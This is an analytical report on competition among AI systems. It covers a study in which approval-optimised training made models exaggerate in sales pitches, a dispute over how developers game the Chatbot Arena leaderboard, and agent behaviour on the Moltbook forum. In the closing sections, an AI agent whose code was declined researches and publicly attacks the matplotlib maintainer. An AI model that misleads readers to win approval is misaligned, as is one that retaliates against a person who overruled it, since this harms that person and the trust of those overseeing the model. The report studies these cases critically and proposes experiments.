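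The model learns to exaggerate because a draft only has to beat the other draft, so a good honest pitch loses to a slightly more exciting one. If the researchers instead kept every pitch that at least half the readers found convincing, and almost all honest pitches met this standard, exaggeration would bring almost no advantage.

As with Frank's positional externalities, the advantage disappears once every seller exaggerates equally well, and customers end up worse informed. A seller can then get ahead only by inventing something better.

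### Competition or approval?

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but their experiment can't separate the effects of competition from those of optimising for approval in general. During training, each message competed only with another draft by the same model. No rival seller lost customers or changed its pitches in response. A company with no competitors could also train its model on whichever pitch sold best, and would probably get similar results.

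A control group could settle part of this question. Readers would rate messages one at a time from 1 to 10, and the researchers would train the model on every message that scored at least 7. If misconduct rose just as much, seeking approval would be enough to cause it. Another group of models could train on drafts picked at random, to check whether training a model on its own writing makes it less accurate. To study competition, the researchers could train two models against each other and see whether misconduct grew faster than when one model trained alone.

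Competition may have more effect on whether companies use such training at all. A seller that refuses to exaggerate may lose customers to one that exaggerates, and the training takes little compute. One run in the study took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's filters blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

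### Winning without wanting to win

The study gives little reason to think that the models wanted readers to admire them. A model had no rank that lasted beyond a comparison, and winning brought it no money, computing time or further customers. In rejection fine-tuning, the model didn't receive the votes. Training selected for messages like the winning ones by making them more likely, and it would have worked the same way if readers had preferred short words.

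Text feedback is a slightly harder case, because a model that learns to predict readers' thoughts has some of the knowledge it would need to win those readers over deliberately. But a model can predict their thoughts without wanting to win them over. If text feedback had given the models a desire to win, one might also expect it to produce more misconduct than rejection fine-tuning, but El and Zou found that the two had similar effects on average.

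Researchers could test whether a trained model aims to win by telling it, for example, that its next readers prefer pitches that begin with the product's faults, without asking it to write such a pitch. A model that aims to win should switch to the new style, while one that has only acquired a habit should continue to exaggerate. Researchers would need to run the same test on the untrained model, since it might also switch merely because the prompt hints at it.

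### Developers competing for the top of a leaderboard

Developers also use comparisons to choose which version of a model to release. On Chatbot Arena, a public website founded in 2023, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates ability from wins and losses. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with score R₁ beats one with score R₂ with probability

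1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

A high leaderboard rank attracts press coverage and customers, and it may bring data too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2%. When they trained a model partly on such data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. If leading models appear more often, their developers collect more data and can use it to stay in the lead.

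Singh and colleagues mainly objected that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

This practice can raise a developer's rank in two ways. One is luck, because a score is an estimate and identical models get different scores. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

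Voters may also really prefer some versions to others. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine models scored between them, though some of that gap may have been luck. In a simulation, they found that a developer could gain much more by testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

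### The leaderboard's reply

LMArena, which runs the site, rejected most of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how much the versions differed, a value the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises the published score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

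The 11-point figure is compatible with the calculation for identical copies. It implies a standard error of about 5 points, as expected with four times as many votes. LMArena is also right that new votes remove the effect of luck, because a model that was lucky in its first votes will probably be less lucky in the next.

LMArena's answer about the two identical copies is less convincing. It argued that their margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not really different. But a developer that publishes the higher of two scores still gains from the error, and the 17-point gap between the copies was enough to pass four models.

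New votes do not remove the second advantage, because if voters like one of the 27 versions best, they will probably still like it best after its release. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is good depends on how well the votes reflect quality. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from Singh and colleagues' findings that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models do long and consequential tasks. This conclusion is an interpretation, as voters may also recognise and reward a correct answer.

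Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in LMArena that was customised to suit human preferences. The ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised.

Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that had entered models and thought the site showed them too rarely. LMArena (2026) reports that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, which it began doing in September 2025, a few months after the dispute. Some of the disagreement was only about definitions. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. The smaller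 figure covered only models that Singh and colleagues counted as fully open source, which excluded models such as Llama, whose weights are public. Their estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

### What has changed since

The site, now called Arena, has adopted some of the proposals. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" since September 2025 until enough people have voted on the released versions. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises a public list of retired models. Developers that offer early access on the site must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, which should prevent a repeat of the confusion over Llama 4.

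But Singh and colleagues also wanted the site to publish every private score and limit how many versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw a version before its test is complete. A developer can therefore choose the version that voters like best.

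Arena has also begun to rank models on more than votes. In June 2026 it added a ranking based on what happens when users give agents real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to ask again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. If customers care about this index, developers will have a reason to select models that are more honest, but also models whose dishonesty the index fails to detect.

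## Agents in public: the Moltbook forum and an attack on a software maintainer

On Moltbook, a public forum that opened in late January 2026, AI agents vote on each other's posts, whereas on Chatbot Arena people vote on the models' answers. Each Moltbook agent has a running score based on these votes. No researcher set up a contest there or told the agents that they were rivals, so if they worked to raise their scores, this would be evidence that agents compete for standing outside the laboratory. But people configure these agents and can intervene at any time, so it is hard to tell whether an attempt to raise a score came from the agent or from a person.

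The same difficulty arises with a single agent that became well known in February 2026. It submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, declined the code, and the agent published an attack on him.

### Votes, scores and karma

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) explains that Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents can post in communities devoted to particular topics, comment on each other's posts, vote them up or down, and follow one another. The agents in the study's data run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use online accounts without a person approving each step.

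*MoltNet* (2026) defines a post's score as its upvotes minus its downvotes, and an agent's karma as a cumulative measure of approval for its posts and comments. The feed can rank posts by score, so votes affect what other agents read next. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the homepage also had a karma leaderboard. Most of the agents have other work, such as personal assistance or programming, and visit the forum on the side.

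De Marzo and colleagues collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, from the forum's first day to October 6, 2026. The number of agents posting or commenting each week peaked at about 124,000 shortly after the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

Attention was very unequal. The 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments received about 62% of all comments. Spam explains part of this, because automated accounts flooded a few posts with roughly 10 million comments, about half of those collected. De Marzo and colleagues left the flooded posts out of their analysis and still found that a few posts attracted far more discussion than the rest, as on Reddit.

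Attention also faded quickly. Posts gained comments at a rate roughly inversely proportional to their age. After one day, a post had on average 99.4% of the upvotes it would have after three days.

The main difference from Reddit concerns approval. On Reddit, posts with ten times as many comments have about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, average upvotes grow in proportion to

(number of comments)^0.79,

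so ten times as many comments go with only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible reasons and rejected them all. Downvotes are too rare to matter, at about 0.3% of votes. The pattern also persists among posts of the same age, among authors of similar standing, and whether the comments mostly agree or disagree. A general reluctance to upvote wouldn't explain it either. If every agent upvoted half as often, posts of every size would have half as many upvotes, but the upvotes would still grow in proportion to the comments. The cause remains unknown.

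### Popularity that nobody sought

Such unequal attention can arise even if no author cares about votes, so it doesn't by itself show that the agents compete for it.

Suppose two equally good posts have one upvote each. Each new voter picks a post with probability equal to its share of the votes so far, perhaps because the feed shows the leading post more often. After 98 more votes, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is about a 50% chance that one post has at least 75 of the 100 votes. If each voter had tossed a coin instead, the chance would be less than one in a million. The only difference between the two cases is whether voters follow earlier voters, since the posters did nothing to affect the votes in either one.

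De Marzo and colleagues believe that something like this happens on Moltbook, where agents follow majorities and connect to content that is already popular. The agents that bid up luxury goods after seeing them on others may have created fashions in a similar way. Evidence that agents seek attention would have to come from the behavior of the agents that write the posts, such as asking for votes or changing the subject after a low score.

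It is also unclear whether karma amounts to status, which would require agents to treat high-ranked authors better. Upvotes correlate more closely with the author's karma (0.48) than with the size of the discussion (0.32), but upvotes are part of what karma measures, so an author of popular posts will have high karma even if readers ignore karma entirely. Upvotes also correlate with the author's number of followers (0.46), but followers may simply see more of that author's posts. Fame elsewhere doesn't seem to help. Posts by agents with a verified account on the social network X averaged 5.3 upvotes, compared with 7.2 for the others, though this covers only 36 agents, two of which wrote more than a third of the posts. To test whether agents favour rank itself, Moltbook could show readers the same post with different karma figures next to the author's name.

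Agents that wanted supporters might also reply to those who comment on their posts. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers the forum up to the end of July, found that most exchanges went one way, while people on Reddit replied to each other much more. This suggests that the agents comment on whatever they happen to read, although an agent that only wants publicity may also leave comments unanswered.

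### Self-promotion and the people behind it

Some accounts advertised themselves. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by how often the shortest path between two other agents in the network passes through them. KingMolt, whose profile read "The King of Moltbook", ranked ninth. Another agent on the list described itself as "speedrunning Moltbook karma". Two of the top three accounts promoted the same publication about fashion, music and art.

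These profiles are poor evidence of what the agents wanted. An owner may have written them, and a language model that reads in its profile that it is a king will probably write like one. The publication presumably needed readers, so its agents would have promoted it whether or not they cared about being popular.

Other posts had little to do with approval. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes groups of nearly identical posts that consist of commands to create CLAW and MBC-20 digital tokens, and others in which agents verify their identity for an outside service. These posts can probably serve their purpose even if nobody votes for them.

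Researchers disagree about how far people were involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the interaction loop. But the security firm Wiz, which De Marzo and colleagues cite, found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered at the time, an average of 88 each, and that the forum had no way to check whether an account belonged to an autonomous agent. The number of agents that ever posted or commented equals only about 12% of those 1.5 million accounts, so the Wiz figure mostly describes inactive accounts and doesn't show how many people controlled the active ones.

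In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots. He notes it is unclear whether these people wrote the posts themselves or told their agents what to write.

De Marzo and colleagues think it implausible that people controlled individual interactions, because there were so many. That is a good argument that people didn't type most of the comments, but it doesn't show that the agents chose what to do. A short script can post the same comment a thousand times, and the flooded threads suggest that some did. The three figures for registered accounts, early activity and spam measure different things, so they can't be combined to estimate how much of the forum's activity came from agents acting on their own.

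### What a high score brought

An agent that pursues rank as a strategy should make little effort to raise its score if the score brings nothing. A high score brought a post more readers when the feed ranked posts by score, but usually for no more than about a day. High karma could bring a place on the leaderboard. De Marzo and colleagues don't mention either bringing money, computing time or special access.

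An agent with something to sell could gain customers from a popular post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* describes one such agent, among the most central in its data, that offered to help others launch their own tokens. A personal assistant that visits between errands has nothing to sell, so it lacks this reason to seek votes. If agents seek votes as a strategy, sellers should seek them much harder than assistants do, and sellers should stop if Moltbook hides scores and sorts the feed at random. If both groups seek votes equally hard, the more likely explanation is that they are imitating human forums, since people on Reddit also collect karma they can't spend. None of the published figures separates the two groups.

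The owners' interests complicate the comparison. The homepage displayed social media accounts linked to some agents, so an owner could enjoy the attention even if the agent gained nothing. If an agent seeks karma because its owner asked it to, it is following an instruction, and the wish for status is the owner's.

### A declined contribution

The matplotlib case involves one agent instead of thousands, and the agent left a detailed public record. It was called MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code.

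On February 10, the agent proposed replacing one function with a faster one in three places in matplotlib's code. The proposal, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cites a benchmark in which the new version took 36% less time, about 13 millionths of a second instead of 21. In his second post on the case, Shambaugh explains that he, not the agent, had found this improvement, described the solution and run the benchmarks, which took him longer than changing the code would have.

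Shambaugh had left the change undone so that a new programmer could learn from making it. Willison (2026) notes that the task was labelled "Good first issue". It was a small rival prize, because if the agent completed it, no beginner could. Matplotlib also requires a human to be involved in any new contribution. He closed the agent's proposal, commenting that the task was for human contributors.

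The agent then searched his past contributions, wrote a post of about 1,100 words attacking him and published it on its own website. Under the closed proposal, it linked to the post and added, in a comment that Willison quotes, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The agent immediately published a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), summarising the case against Shambaugh. It argued that he was a hypocrite because the project had accepted his 25% speedup but closed the agent's 36% speedup, a figure from Shambaugh's own benchmark. It also argued that he was protecting his ego because AI threatened him. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent listed writing a "scathing" post, linking to it under the closed proposal and making it a permanent public record. It concluded, among other lessons, that research is "weaponizable" and that one should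 fight back. It planned to watch whether he responded, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

The agent soon apologised in a post, a copy of which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. It admitted that its response had been personal and unfair, accepted that maintainers have good reasons to set limits, and promised to read a project's policies before contributing. However, it left the attack online.

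Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its website without reading his account. The attack didn't get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the particular machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from a human either.

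The news site Ars Technica published an article about the case that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site later withdrew the article. Meanwhile, the agent kept offering code to other projects.

### The operator's instructions

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the episode a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. It isn't known which model wrote the attack, because the operator switched between models from several companies.

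In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says they gave the agent very little guidance. They told it to find and fix bugs in scientific projects, check GitHub regularly for replies, and blog often about its work and its dealings with others there. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking for permission. After it reported the negative reactions to its attack, the operator told it to "act more professional".

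In the statement, the operator denies having told the agent to attack, then continues, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The rest of the statement suggests that the operator meant "did not tell".

OpenClaw agents also have a file called SOUL.md, which describes their personality and which they can edit. The standard version describes the agent as "becoming someone". This agent's version described it as important and as a "scientific programming God". It instructed the agent to have strong opinions, say when it thought something was wrong, support free speech and not give in to pressure from humans or other AIs if it was right. But it also included a preference for charm over cruelty, and what it called the only real rule began with a crude instruction not to behave badly towards others.

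### Who decided on the attack?

Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person pretended to be an agent or prompted a chatbot by hand.

Good evidence supports the low odds that a human was posing as the agent. In an earlier post, Shambaugh describes activity records that show the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that period. The agent also wrote long posts faster than a person could have researched them. The operator's statement, by contrast, has spelling mistakes and wanders from point to point.

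The same evidence does much less to rule out an instruction from the operator. A five-word message would have been enough, and the agent could have done the rest by itself. The public records show what the account did on GitHub, but not what the operator told the agent. The operator is anonymous, has an interest in playing down their part, and could have altered the personality file before publishing it. The apology and the lack of further attacks make deliberate trolling less likely, but an operator who got more publicity than expected might also have told the agent to apologize and stop. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) accordingly lists the case as an attack that the agent "allegedly" published.

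Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to potential victims, since personal attacks are easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. But it matters a great deal for judging the agent's motives. If the operator ordered the attack, the case shows only that the agent would carry it out.

### Strategy, quarrel or persona

If the agent did act without an order, attacking Shambaugh could have been a way to get its code accepted. He controlled access to the project, and public pressure might have made him or his colleagues reconsider. The plan to appeal to the other maintainers fits this explanation, as does the search for something embarrassing in his record.

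The attack was a poor strategy. The agent's task was to improve scientific software in general, and it could have moved on to another project within minutes, as it later did. Attacking a volunteer was unlikely to make volunteers on other projects more willing to accept its code. The agent could also have asked for clarification, an even simpler option that it named in its apology. Its failure to do so is some evidence that the attack was not strategic, although a strategic agent can also misjudge what will work.

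The attack also resembles a familiar kind of online quarrel. Programmers have long accused each other of gatekeeping, and the aggrieved party often digs up old contributions, publishes the evidence and blames the opponent's behaviour on insecurity. These quarrels often end with a public apology and lessons learned. An agent imitating this pattern would write much the same posts even if it had no plan for getting its code accepted. Imitation would also explain why it accused a stranger of having a fragile ego, without evidence and in a way that was unlikely to persuade him.

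Even the talk of war may reveal less than it seems to. *Two Hours of War* describes the "Counterattack" alongside technical details and trouble with a command-line tool, and covers what the agent did, what it learned and what it would do next. The operator had asked for regular posts of this kind, so the agent may have written up the quarrel as a progress report because it wrote up everything that way.

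The personality file suggests a more specific explanation for the attack. A programming god who never backs down would be expected to take offence when a volunteer rejects his code because of what he is. Playing that character is a form of imitation, as is copying a quarrel, but the two have different practical implications. Operators can prevent most attacks by writing milder files if the persona was responsible, but that may not be enough if the model starts a quarrel whenever somebody rejects its work in a certain way.

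Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. That is only weak evidence that the standard file rarely leads to one, because OpenClaw had been available for only about two weeks and nobody knows how many of its agents had been turned down by then.

The other explanations have less support. The agent might have had a drive for recognition and attacked Shambaugh for refusing it, but then it would probably have kept demanding recognition from matplotlib, and it gave up within days at most. However, it may have given up because its operator advised it to act more professionally. Training might have rewarded some of the models for persisting after a setback, but we can't check this without knowing which of them wrote the attack.

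An experiment could separate strategy from imitation better than any further study of the posts. Researchers could give copies of an OpenClaw agent the same task in a private mock-up of GitHub and have a simulated maintainer reject their code. They would tell half of the copies that the maintainer could still change the decision, and the other half that the project had closed for good. Strategic agents should attack only in the first case, if at all. Agents acting out a quarrel or a persona should attack about equally often in both. Researchers could also measure how much the persona contributed by running the experiment with both the standard personality file and this agent's version.

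Even if the persona clearly affected the agent's behavior, its origin would still be uncertain. Parts of the file sound human, including the misspelled line about being a god, while others sound like a language model. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down was added or last changed. The operator also told Shambaugh that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, so it may have revised its own personality after reading what other agents, or the people behind them, had written there.
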